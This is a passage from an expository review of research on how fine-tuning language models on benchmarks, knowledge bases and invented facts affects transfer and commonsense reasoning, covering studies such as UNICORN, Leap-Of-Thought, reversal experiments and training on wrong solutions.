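| SocialIQA | 47.3% | 49.3% | 51.0–53.1% | 76.9% |

In this comparison, training on another benchmark usually raised scores by 1 to 6 points, while training on CycIC may have lowered them somewhat. The two studies used different training code and different methods of choosing an answer, so differences of a few points are uncertain. But most of what Kejriwal and Shen call a loss seems to be a gain that didn't carry over to another benchmark, rather than an ability the model lost.

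The models' answers also suggest that they relied heavily on pre-training. On PIQA, the four models trained on other benchmarks all answered the same 762 questions correctly and the same 180 incorrectly, so they agreed on 51% of the test. If their errors were independent, they would have agreed on about 22%. Part of this agreement is because some questions are easier than others for any model.

Questions in aNLI and PIQA have only two options, so models that all get a question wrong must give the same wrong answer. Kejriwal and Shen noticed this agreement among the four models and suggested that the models might favour certain options whatever the question, but the agreement would occur either way.

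Studies with a proper baseline usually find that training on other benchmarks helps modestly when the model also trains on the target benchmark. In *UNICORN on RAINBOW*, Lourie, Le Bras and colleagues (2021) trained T5-large, with 770 million parameters, on five commonsense benchmarks and then on a sixth. Whichever of the six came last, the model scored 0.2 to 2.0 points higher on it than after training on that benchmark alone. In *Abductive Commonsense Reasoning*, Bhagavatula, Le Bras and colleagues (2019) found that training BERT on aNLI first raised its score on DPR, the small set of student-written pronoun puzzles, from 72.5% to 86.0%. On HellaSwag, which has far more training questions, the score fell from 46.7% to 46.1%. These results fit with WinoGrande's transfer to other pronoun tests and suggest that training on another benchmark helps most when the target has few examples of its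 own.

Lourie and colleagues also concluded that question-answering benchmarks transfer well to one another but that knowledge bases don't transfer well to them. However, they trained on the benchmarks in sequence, which worked best, and mixed the triples from ConceptNet and ATOMIC with the target benchmark's questions, so the comparison was unfair to the knowledge bases. When they mixed in the other benchmarks the same way, the average score was 78.1%, compared with 79.2% with the triples and 78.9% with the target's questions alone.

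### Changing less of the model

The group behind the question generator also asked whether poor transfer comes from the way fine-tuning works. Ma, Ilievski and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Strategies for Generalizable Commonsense Reasoning with Pre-trained Models*, compared three methods:

- Full fine-tuning adjusts all the model's parameters, about 400 million in BART.
- Prefix-tuning leaves those parameters fixed and trains a small number of new ones, 1.44 million in BART, that influence how the model processes its input.
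- Autoprompt changes no parameters and searches for ten extra words or word pieces to add to the input.

The human-written training data came from two datasets: ProtoQA, which has questions like those in a television quiz, such as "Name a vegetable that is about as big as your head," and CommonGen, a sentence-writing dataset. On ProtoQA, BART's score for its first ten answers was 62.6% with fine-tuning, 62.9% with prefix-tuning and 44.6% with Autoprompt, compared with 37.5% for the untrained model. But for its first answer alone, BART scored 53.6% with fine-tuning and 45.5% with prefix-tuning.

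The group then removed every ProtoQA training example whose answer shared a word with the test answers. Scores fell sharply for the fine-tuned models and less for the prefix-tuned ones. Autoprompt's score hardly changed and was now the highest. Fine-tuning on only the training questions most similar to the test questions worked as well as using all of them. Much of the gain from fine-tuning on ProtoQA therefore probably came from learning specific answers rather than a more general skill.

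The CommonGen experiment separates the effect of unfamiliar content from the effect of having less data. The table gives BART's BLEU score, which measures how many word sequences the model's sentences share with human-written ones.

| Training data | Examples | Fine-tuning | Prefix-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full set | 67,398 | 34.9 | 34.4 |
| Random subset | 17,914 | 34.1 | 33.4 |
| Subset with little overlap with the test | 17,914 | 31.5 | 32.8 |

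Fine-tuning scored 2.6 points lower on the low-overlap subset than on the random subset, while prefix-tuning scored 0.6 points lower. Two other measures showed the same pattern. Autoprompt failed completely on this task, scoring 0.3 even on the full set.

Prefix-tuning did no better than fine-tuning on reworded questions. The researchers changed 30 ProtoQA questions so that the right answers were different, for example by replacing "your head" with "your fist". Accuracy fell from 54.8% to 42.3% with fine-tuning and from 53.6% to 42.3% with prefix-tuning. With both methods, 44.7% of the answers to the new questions repeated answers to the original ones. Part of the drop may have occurred because the researchers picked original questions that the models had answered at least partly correctly.

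Training fewer parameters doesn't make a newer model transfer reliably either. *Latent Traits and Cross-Task Transfer* (2025) used LoRA, another method that trains a small set of added parameters, on Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters. Training on one dataset could help with a second even when training on the second didn't help with the first. Results on other datasets also depended on features that have little to do with knowledge, such as the length of the training answers and the balance of the labels.

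### A model with no training on the knowledge base

Feldman, Davison and Rush (2019), in *Commonsense Knowledge Mining from Pretrained Models*, compared models trained on ConceptNet with a BERT model that had only its pre-training. The task was to judge whether a triple is true. Their program turned each triple into several possible sentences, and GPT-2 chose the most natural. BERT then scored the triple:

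score = λ log p(t | h, r) − log p(t | r)

Here h is the head, r the relation and t the tail. The first term is high when BERT assigns the tail a high probability given the head. The second term lowers the score of tails that would be probable with any head. The weight λ sets the balance between the two terms, and the final score averages this value with the one for predicting the head from the tail.

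| Model | ConceptNet test (F1) | Facts from Wikipedia (0 to 4) |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, not trained on ConceptNet | 78.8 | 3.00 |
| Deep neural network, trained on ConceptNet | 89.2 | 2.50 |
| Factorized model, trained on ConceptNet | 89.0 | 2.61 |
| Prototypical model, trained on ConceptNet | 79.4 | 2.55 |

F1 combines the share of accepted triples that are true with the share of true triples that the model accepts. For the Wikipedia test, people rated the 100 triples that each model scored highest. BERT did worst on the ConceptNet test and best on the Wikipedia test. Earlier research had found that many of the ConceptNet test triples are rephrased training triples, which gives the trained models an advantage on that test.

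This is weaker evidence against training on a knowledge base than it seems. The trained models were small networks without BERT's pre-training, so BERT may have scored higher because it was trained on far more text. Feldman and colleagues also chose λ using ratings of the same kind as those in the table, which favours their model. Writing the sentences differently lowered BERT's rating to 2.56, about the same as the trained models' ratings. A fairer test would compare BERT before and after training on ConceptNet.

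*Question* (2024), a later comparison of models on reading comprehension, found that models fine-tuned on the SQuAD2 dataset mostly beat untuned large language models on that dataset. But Llama 3.1, with 70 billion parameters, beat all the fine-tuned models on three of five other datasets. Llama is far larger than RoBERTa, the best fine-tuned model on most of those five, so this comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of fine-tuning.

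### How much to blame the generator

Kejriwal and Shen's five benchmarks differ in how much of the text a machine wrote.

| Benchmark | Machine-generated part |
|---|---|
| aNLI | None, but a model selected the hardest pairs of answers |
| PIQA | None |
| SocialIQA | Initial question templates, which people could edit |
| HellaSwag | Wrong endings |
| CycIC | Questions and answers |

Sap, Rashkin and colleagues (2019) explain in *SocialIQA* that crowd workers wrote all of the benchmark's answers, though Kejriwal and Shen describe some as machine-generated. Some wrong answers were right answers to a different question about the same situation. In *PIQA* (2019), people wrote each goal, along with a solution and a "trick", which is a similar solution that would fail.

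When RoBERTa was trained on one of aNLI, PIQA and SocialIQA and tested on another, it lost an average of 41% of its chance-corrected score. A model can therefore lose much of its score on a new test even when people wrote all the answers it was trained on. Training on HellaSwag led to the same average loss on these three tests, even though its wrong endings are machine-written, and training on CycIC led to a loss of 58%.

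CycIC's questions may partly explain its poor transfer. Davis (2020), in *Question templates in the CycIC training set*, found 673 questions about a bet, such as whether any sea is a picnic ham. The person who makes the bet wins in nearly all of them, so a model can usually answer correctly without considering what the bet is about. Another template produced 639 questions about when April returned a missed call, although only 288 different combinations of times are possible. Learning patterns like these helps a model on CycIC but not on other benchmarks. CycIC also had the smallest training set, so the generator may not be the only cause of its poor transfer.

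Experiments that hide the question show how well a model can score from the answers alone. These scores are for BERT-large and include results on SWAG, HellaSwag's predecessor, for which a simpler language model generated the wrong endings.

| Benchmark | Who wrote the wrong answers | Answers only | Full question | Share of the above-chance score from answers alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWAG | Language model | 74.8% | 86.7% | 81% |
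| aNLI | People | 59.5% | 68.9% | 50% |
| SocialIQA | People | 45.5% | 66.0% | 37% |

People leave artifacts too, but the machine-written endings were much easier to recognise. Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) tested a SWAG-trained BERT on *HellaSwag*, whose wrong endings came from a better language model. The SWAG-trained BERT scored 34.6%, compared with 46.7% for BERT trained on HellaSwag and 25% for guessing. Much of this poor transfer was due to the generator, although Zellers and colleagues had also chosen the new endings to be hard for BERT.

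Reading comprehension shows a similar mix of general and generator-specific losses. In *MultiQA*, Talmor and Berant (2019) trained models on one dataset and tested them on others, mostly with human-written questions. The models had to pick out the exact answer from a text, so guessing would score close to zero. Even the best other training set gave scores 31.5% lower on average than the target dataset's own training set. BERT's largest loss, 76%, was on WikiHop, whose questions come from a knowledge base and are not in ordinary English.

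However, generated training data doesn't always transfer worse. RoBERTa-large trained on questions from Ma and colleagues' generator scored higher on aNLI, PIQA and SocialIQA than any model in Kejriwal and Shen's study that had trained on a benchmark other than the one tested. But there were far more of the generated questions, and they shared a source with SocialIQA.

Almost nothing carried over in RICA, which is worse than ordinary transfer loss. But Kejriwal and Shen's measure would need a good score from a model trained on human-worded RICA statements, and the models that Zhou and colleagues apparently trained on such statements also stayed near 50%. The generated sentences may have made the result worse, but replacing them with human-worded ones did not fix it.

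## Experiments that control exactly which facts and rules a model is taught

Training on human-worded statements did not help RICA's models, and the reason can't be determined from benchmark scores, because nobody knows which of the tested facts a model had learned before fine-tuning. Some researchers avoid this problem by inventing facts that no model can have seen, or by checking which real facts a model has learned and then testing whether it can use them. Their results suggest that a model can store a fact without being able to use it, and that training on some facts can improve its use of others.

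### Teaching a model to use facts it already has

In *Leap-Of-Thought*, Talmor, Tafjord and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on about 31,000 examples generated by a program from ConceptNet and WordNet. Each example has a claim to judge and usually some statements to help. For the claim that a whale has a belly button, the statements include that mammals have belly buttons and that fish don't. To choose between them, the model needs to know that a whale is a mammal. The program left this kind of link out of half the training examples so that the model had to supply it. When the program didn't leave links out, the model learned to answer "false" whenever one was missing.

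The 1,289 test examples followed the same sentence patterns as the training set, but their subjects and objects did not appear in it. So the fine-tuning can't have directly taught the model that whales are mammals. The researchers also tested a rule about parts that was not in the training data: if a hand has cells and cells have atoms, then a hand has atoms.

| Model and test | No helpful statements | Rule and link given | Only the rule given |
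|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, categories | 65.2% | 99.7% | 88.8% |
| RoBERTa, parts | 70.8% | 99.4% | 86.9% |
| RoBERTa trained on two other datasets, categories | 65.4% | 98.4% | 79.1% |
| ESIM, an older network, categories | 61.3% | 79.8% | 76.1% |

With only the rule given, RoBERTa scored almost 24 points higher than it did without help. To trace the remaining errors, Talmor and colleagues tested the fine-tuned model directly on the missing links, such as whether a whale is a mammal and whether it is a fish. The model judged claims correctly 99.7% of the time when it got all the links right, 70.0% when it got some wrong, and 13.0% when it got them all wrong. Guessing would give 50% in each group, so the 13.0% suggests that the model was reasoning correctly from incorrect links. Adding the correct links wherever the model had one wrong raised the overall score from 88.8% to 98.3%.

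Pre-training might also have influenced the model's answer about whales and belly buttons. In another version, the researchers used made-up properties, such as belonging to "group-1", so that the model could do no better than 50% without the statements. It scored 76.9% with them, and 94.1% once the researchers corrected the facts it had wrong.

This is good evidence that fine-tuning on generated examples can teach a model to apply knowledge from pre-training. It fits Elazar and colleagues' argument that a training set should teach the task and leave the facts to pre-training. Such fine-tuning may also provide practice that RICA's untrained models lacked when they mishandled a fact stated in the same sentence.

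The procedure was narrow, though. In a related experiment on counting, the model learned to reject any additional band member once the statements had named as many people as the band has members. It did this even if one of the statements falsely listed Mick Jagger as a member of the Beatles.

Talmor and colleagues also wrote 185 test items by hand, choosing claims that RoBERTa got wrong without help. Most items required a combination of skills. A model trained on two existing datasets, one on reasoning from stated rules and one of everyday questions, scored 69.2%. Adding the generated examples about categories and counting raised this to 85.4%, or about 30 more correct answers. Training on generated data therefore carried over to human-written items here. But these items include the general rule, which RICA's omit.

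### A fact learned in one direction only

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, compared two ways of teaching invented facts to Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model. They either fine-tuned the model on the facts or put the facts in its prompt.

One of their training sentences is "femp are more dangerous than glon." The dataset has 100 such comparisons, each repeated ten times with different introductory phrases. Fine-tuning on this sentence raises the probability of each word given the words before it, including:

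P(glon | femp are more dangerous than)

The test asks whether glon are "less" or "more" dangerous than femp, which depends on different probabilities:

P(less dangerous than femp | glon are) and P(more dangerous than femp | glon are)

No training sentence about this pair starts with "glon", so training does not directly raise the first of these above the second. A person who understands the sentence can reverse it immediately. The model often can too when the sentence is in its prompt, because it can apply the general rule from pre-training that if A is more dangerous than B, then B is less dangerous than A. After fine-tuning, it has to answer without the sentence in its prompt.

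The other datasets cover fictional celebrities, simple syllogisms and a large set of related facts. A syllogism draws a conclusion from two facts. For example, "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon" together imply that all troff are yomp. The large set copies the structure of real knowledge about 110 categories of animals and objects but replaces the nouns, verbs and adjectives with nonsense words. If "gruds" stands for dogs and "abmes" for mammals, the model might read that gruds are a type of abmes and then have to infer that abmes include gruds.

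| Test | After fine-tuning | With the facts in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Celebrities, reversed | Near zero | Nearly perfect |
| Invented comparisons, reversed | Weaker | Somewhat better |
| Simple syllogisms | Above chance | Much better |
| Related facts, reversed | Above chance | Better |
| Related facts, category with only one known fact | Weak | Hardly better |

In the celebrity experiment, the fine-tuned model also scored below chance because of a consistent habit. It had learned from sentences that gave a name, such as Daphne Barrington, followed by a description, and then had to choose the right name for a description from four options. Guessing would get 25%, but the model scored near zero because it always chose names that had come at the end of training sentences.

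This may help explain why COMET, which also learned its triples in only one direction, did no better than plain GPT-2 on RICA. But one-way training can't be the main problem for models trained on RICA's own statements, because the generator swapped the two entities and so provided both directions.

Lampinen and colleagues found several exceptions to the advantage of putting information in the prompt. For a smaller version of Gemini, fine-tuning worked better on some tests, including syllogisms. Replacing the celebrities' names with nonsense words also lowered the model's score considerably, so such words seem to make a long prompt harder to use.

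The exception most relevant to common sense is that fine-tuning alone had some success with reversals in the set of related facts. A model that has to infer "eagles are a type of bird" from "birds include eagles" may also have been trained on the fact that eagles have wings, which gives it another way to reach the answer.

### Adding the inferences to the training data

Because the model draws better inferences from facts in its prompt than from facts it was fine-tuned on, Lampinen and colleagues had a language model write out these inferences and added them to the fine-tuning data. In one method, the language model rephrased and reversed each sentence separately. In the other, it read the whole training set and listed what followed from combining one document with the rest. Fine-tuning on the enlarged data improved results on every dataset and often beat putting the original facts in the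 prompt.

The instructions for the first method explain part of this gain. They include an example of reversing a comparison, so the added data can contain the exact statements being tested. The model then no longer has to infer them.

In *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026) tested whether training on inferences from some facts helps a model draw inferences from others. They taught Gemini 2.5 Flash two separate sets of invented facts and included inferences in the training data for only the first. On the second set, the model did no better than one with ordinary fine-tuning. It had learned more statements about the first set but apparently no general skill of drawing inferences.

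A different kind of training did carry over. The researchers used reinforcement learning to reward the model for answering correctly after writing out its reasoning. They trained it this way only on the first set of facts, but it then did about as well on the second. Writing down a fact puts it in the model's context, where the model can combine it with others.

Reversals remained difficult when no chain of other facts led to the answer. When asked which celebrity matched a description, the model listed names, recalled each person's description and checked whether it fitted, which turned a backward question into a series of forward ones. This method worked better than ordinary fine-tuning but far worse than putting the facts in the prompt, because the model had to list the right name and often made mistakes when checking.

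### The same fact in different words

RICA did not test human-worded statements of axioms that the model had seen in training. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, ran a similar test with simple facts. They trained Pythia-410M, a model about the size of RoBERTa-large, in two stages:

1. One copy of the model saw 1,000 invented facts about capitals in five forms, such as "Capital of A: B." and "Name the capital of A: B." Another copy saw the same facts only as statements, such as "The capital of A is B."
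2. Both copies then had identical training on 1,000 new capitals, all written as statements.

Both copies could complete the new statements more than 99% of the time, so they had learned the facts equally well. The next table shows how often they gave the right capital when the question took another form. It includes two more versions of the first stage, one with wrong capitals and one with currencies.

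| First-stage training | "- Capital of X:" | "The capital of X:" |
|---|---|---|
| Statements only | 0.0% | 2.4% |
| Capitals in five forms | 97.7% | 99.3% |
| Wrong capitals | 63.9% | 72.4% |
| Currencies | 90.0% | 98.7% |

The copy that had seen only statements in the first stage had stored the new facts but could rarely produce them after a colon. Its score on "- Capital of X:" stayed at zero even with four times as much second-stage training. Jang and colleagues confirmed that it had stored the facts by changing the network's internal state just before the answer. Replacing the state from the failing form with the state from the ordinary statement raised accuracy from 0% to 96.3%. A state taken from a question about another country worked almost as well (95.1%), so the replacement state mainly carried information about how the question was asked rather than the answer.

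First-stage training on wrong capitals still helped a lot, which suggests that it taught a way of retrieving facts. *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers* (2026) similarly reports that fine-tuning taught a model a new way to access facts from pre-training, and that this worked for subjects the fine-tuning had left out.

However, the skill did not extend far beyond the trained wording. "- Capital of X:" differs from one of the five training forms only by a hyphen. On the less similar "X's capital is", training on the five forms raised accuracy only from 3.9% to 16.5%, and on "X capital:" from 0% to 22.7%. RICA's antonyms and paraphrases differ from its training sentences much more than these questions do, so a model could learn a RICA axiom in the generator's wording and still fail on the human-worded version.

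### Longer chains of familiar steps

Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026), in *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, used a task that requires no world knowledge. The model applies a list of operations to a sequence of Greek letters. Starting from αββ, for example, removing the repeat gives αβ, reversing gives βα, and swapping α with β gives αβ. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, either to write out the result of every step (a chain of thought) or to give only the final answer.

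The training data included every individual operation. Some out-of-distribution tests used longer chains than those in training, and others used chains containing an operation that had appeared only on its own in training. The table covers the tests with longer chains.

| Training | 3 steps | 5 steps | 7 steps | 9 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single steps, written out | 91.8% | 63.1% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
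| Three-step chains, written out | 99.3% | 95.7% | 88.9% | 79.3% |
| Three-step chains, answer only | 75.9% | 30.2% | 11.0% | 5.1% |

Most of the improvement came from writing out the steps. This was also true when the training data included reversing only as a single step, never as part of a longer chain. In that test, the model scored 87.1% on nine-step chains with written steps and 5.5% without them. Recording the remaining operations and the current sequence in those steps also helped. Without that record, average accuracy on seven-step chains fell from 85.4% to 67.6%.

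Liang and colleagues prove a bound on how errors build up:

R(whole task) ≤ (Bk / log 2) × Σᵢ R(step i)

R is the average loss, B is the largest possible loss on one token (a word or part of a word), k is the number of tokens written per step, and the sum runs over all the steps. A chain can go wrong only if some step goes wrong, so if each of nine steps has a 1% chance of error, the chain has at most a 9% chance.

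The steps became less reliable in longer chains. The model trained on three-step chains scored 99.3% on three steps but 79.3% on nine. If its errors had been independent and equally likely at every step, it would have scored 98% on nine.

The bound also assumes that the steps in the test resemble the steps in training. If they don't, each step adds a term to the bound that measures the mismatch. This limits what we can learn from the study about common sense, where models often struggle with the individual steps. The Greek-letter task lists the operations to apply, and each has one right result, but to solve a RICA statement, a model has to find the unstated rule itself. Writing out steps can't supply a rule the model never learned, though it could help the model recall one it has stored, as in Chaudhry and colleagues' experiment.

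The researchers also trained models on worked mathematics problems and tested them on GSM8K. Scores barely changed when they selected training problems that differed from GSM8K in topic, number of steps or size of answer. They describe these differences as a shift within one family of data, so the shift is much milder than RICA's change from generated to human-worded sentences.

### Training on failed solutions

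Tian, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Mistakes*, varied whether the training solutions reached the right answer. They had Qwen3-8B solve mathematics problems and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional subjects. They fine-tuned five other models on solutions with right answers, solutions with wrong answers, or an equal mixture of both. Solutions with wrong answers can contain many valid steps, as research on noisy reasoning data has also found.

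The out-of-distribution tests here covered a different subject area from the training data. For models trained on mathematics, they included MMLU, a harder version called MMLU-Pro, and BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. The table gives these models' average score on the three tests.

| Model | Before training | Right answers | Wrong answers | Equal mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 24.1% | 41.5% | 52.4% | 51.7% |
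| Qwen2.5, 7B | 44.5% | 51.4% | 66.2% | 65.6% |
| Qwen2.5, 14B | 53.2% | 65.9% | 75.8% | 76.7% |
| Qwen2.5, 32B | 55.6% | 71.3% | 81.2% | 80.6% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 23.1% | 36.7% | 51.1% | 51.5% |

Training on wrong solutions beat training on right ones by 12 points on average, and training on a mixture did about as well as training on wrong solutions alone. Tian and colleagues attribute this to the variety of errors in the wrong solutions, which they say slows overfitting and leads the model to consider more possibilities when it answers. The wrong solutions probably also come from harder problems on average, because a model fails more often on those, so difficulty may explain part of the gap.

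The result was weaker in the other direction. After training on MMLU, models scored an average of 2 points higher in mathematics when the training solutions were wrong, but the two largest models did not show this advantage. One of the four mathematics tests has only 40 problems.

Mathematics solutions can't have taught the models much of the law or medicine in MMLU, so most of the improvement must have another source. Some of it probably came from learning the answer format. Before training, Llama scored 0.5% on MMLU-Pro, far below what guessing would give, so it presumably failed to answer in the expected form. On MMLU, training on right and wrong mathematics solutions both lowered Llama's score, from 66.5% to 42.0% with right solutions and to 62.1% with wrong ones.

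Tian and colleagues sometimes call MMLU, MMLU-Pro and BBH tests of "common sense", but most MMLU questions ask about things people learn by studying. This is mainly referenced knowledge under Do and colleagues' distinction. The experiment is evidence about how training affects the use of stored knowledge in general, but it doesn't show whether the models became better at everyday inferences.

### How invented facts differ from everyday ones

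Invented facts let these experiments control what a model knows, because before fine-tuning it has no information about femp or the capital of an imaginary country. But they probably make fine-tuning seem to generalize less than it does with real facts. A model has already seen thousands of sentences about dogs, glass and lawyers, with facts stated in many wordings and in both directions. If it learns a new fact about lawyers, it may be able to retrieve that fact in several ways, as Gemini apparently did with some reversals in the set of related facts.

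Models can also learn question formats during pre-training. In Jang and colleagues' experiments, Qwen2.5-1.5B, which is newer and larger than Pythia-410M, answered 60.3% of the "- Capital of X:" questions without any change to its internal state. Pythia-410M's complete failure is therefore a poor guide to how current models perform.

Everyday rules also have exceptions, which the invented facts mostly lack. Talmor and colleagues' program applied the rule that whatever is true of a category is true of its members. The rule correctly implies that whales have belly buttons because they are mammals, but if a knowledge base says that birds can fly, the rule also implies that penguins can. A model can learn to apply such a rule almost perfectly and still lack the common sense to recognize exceptions.
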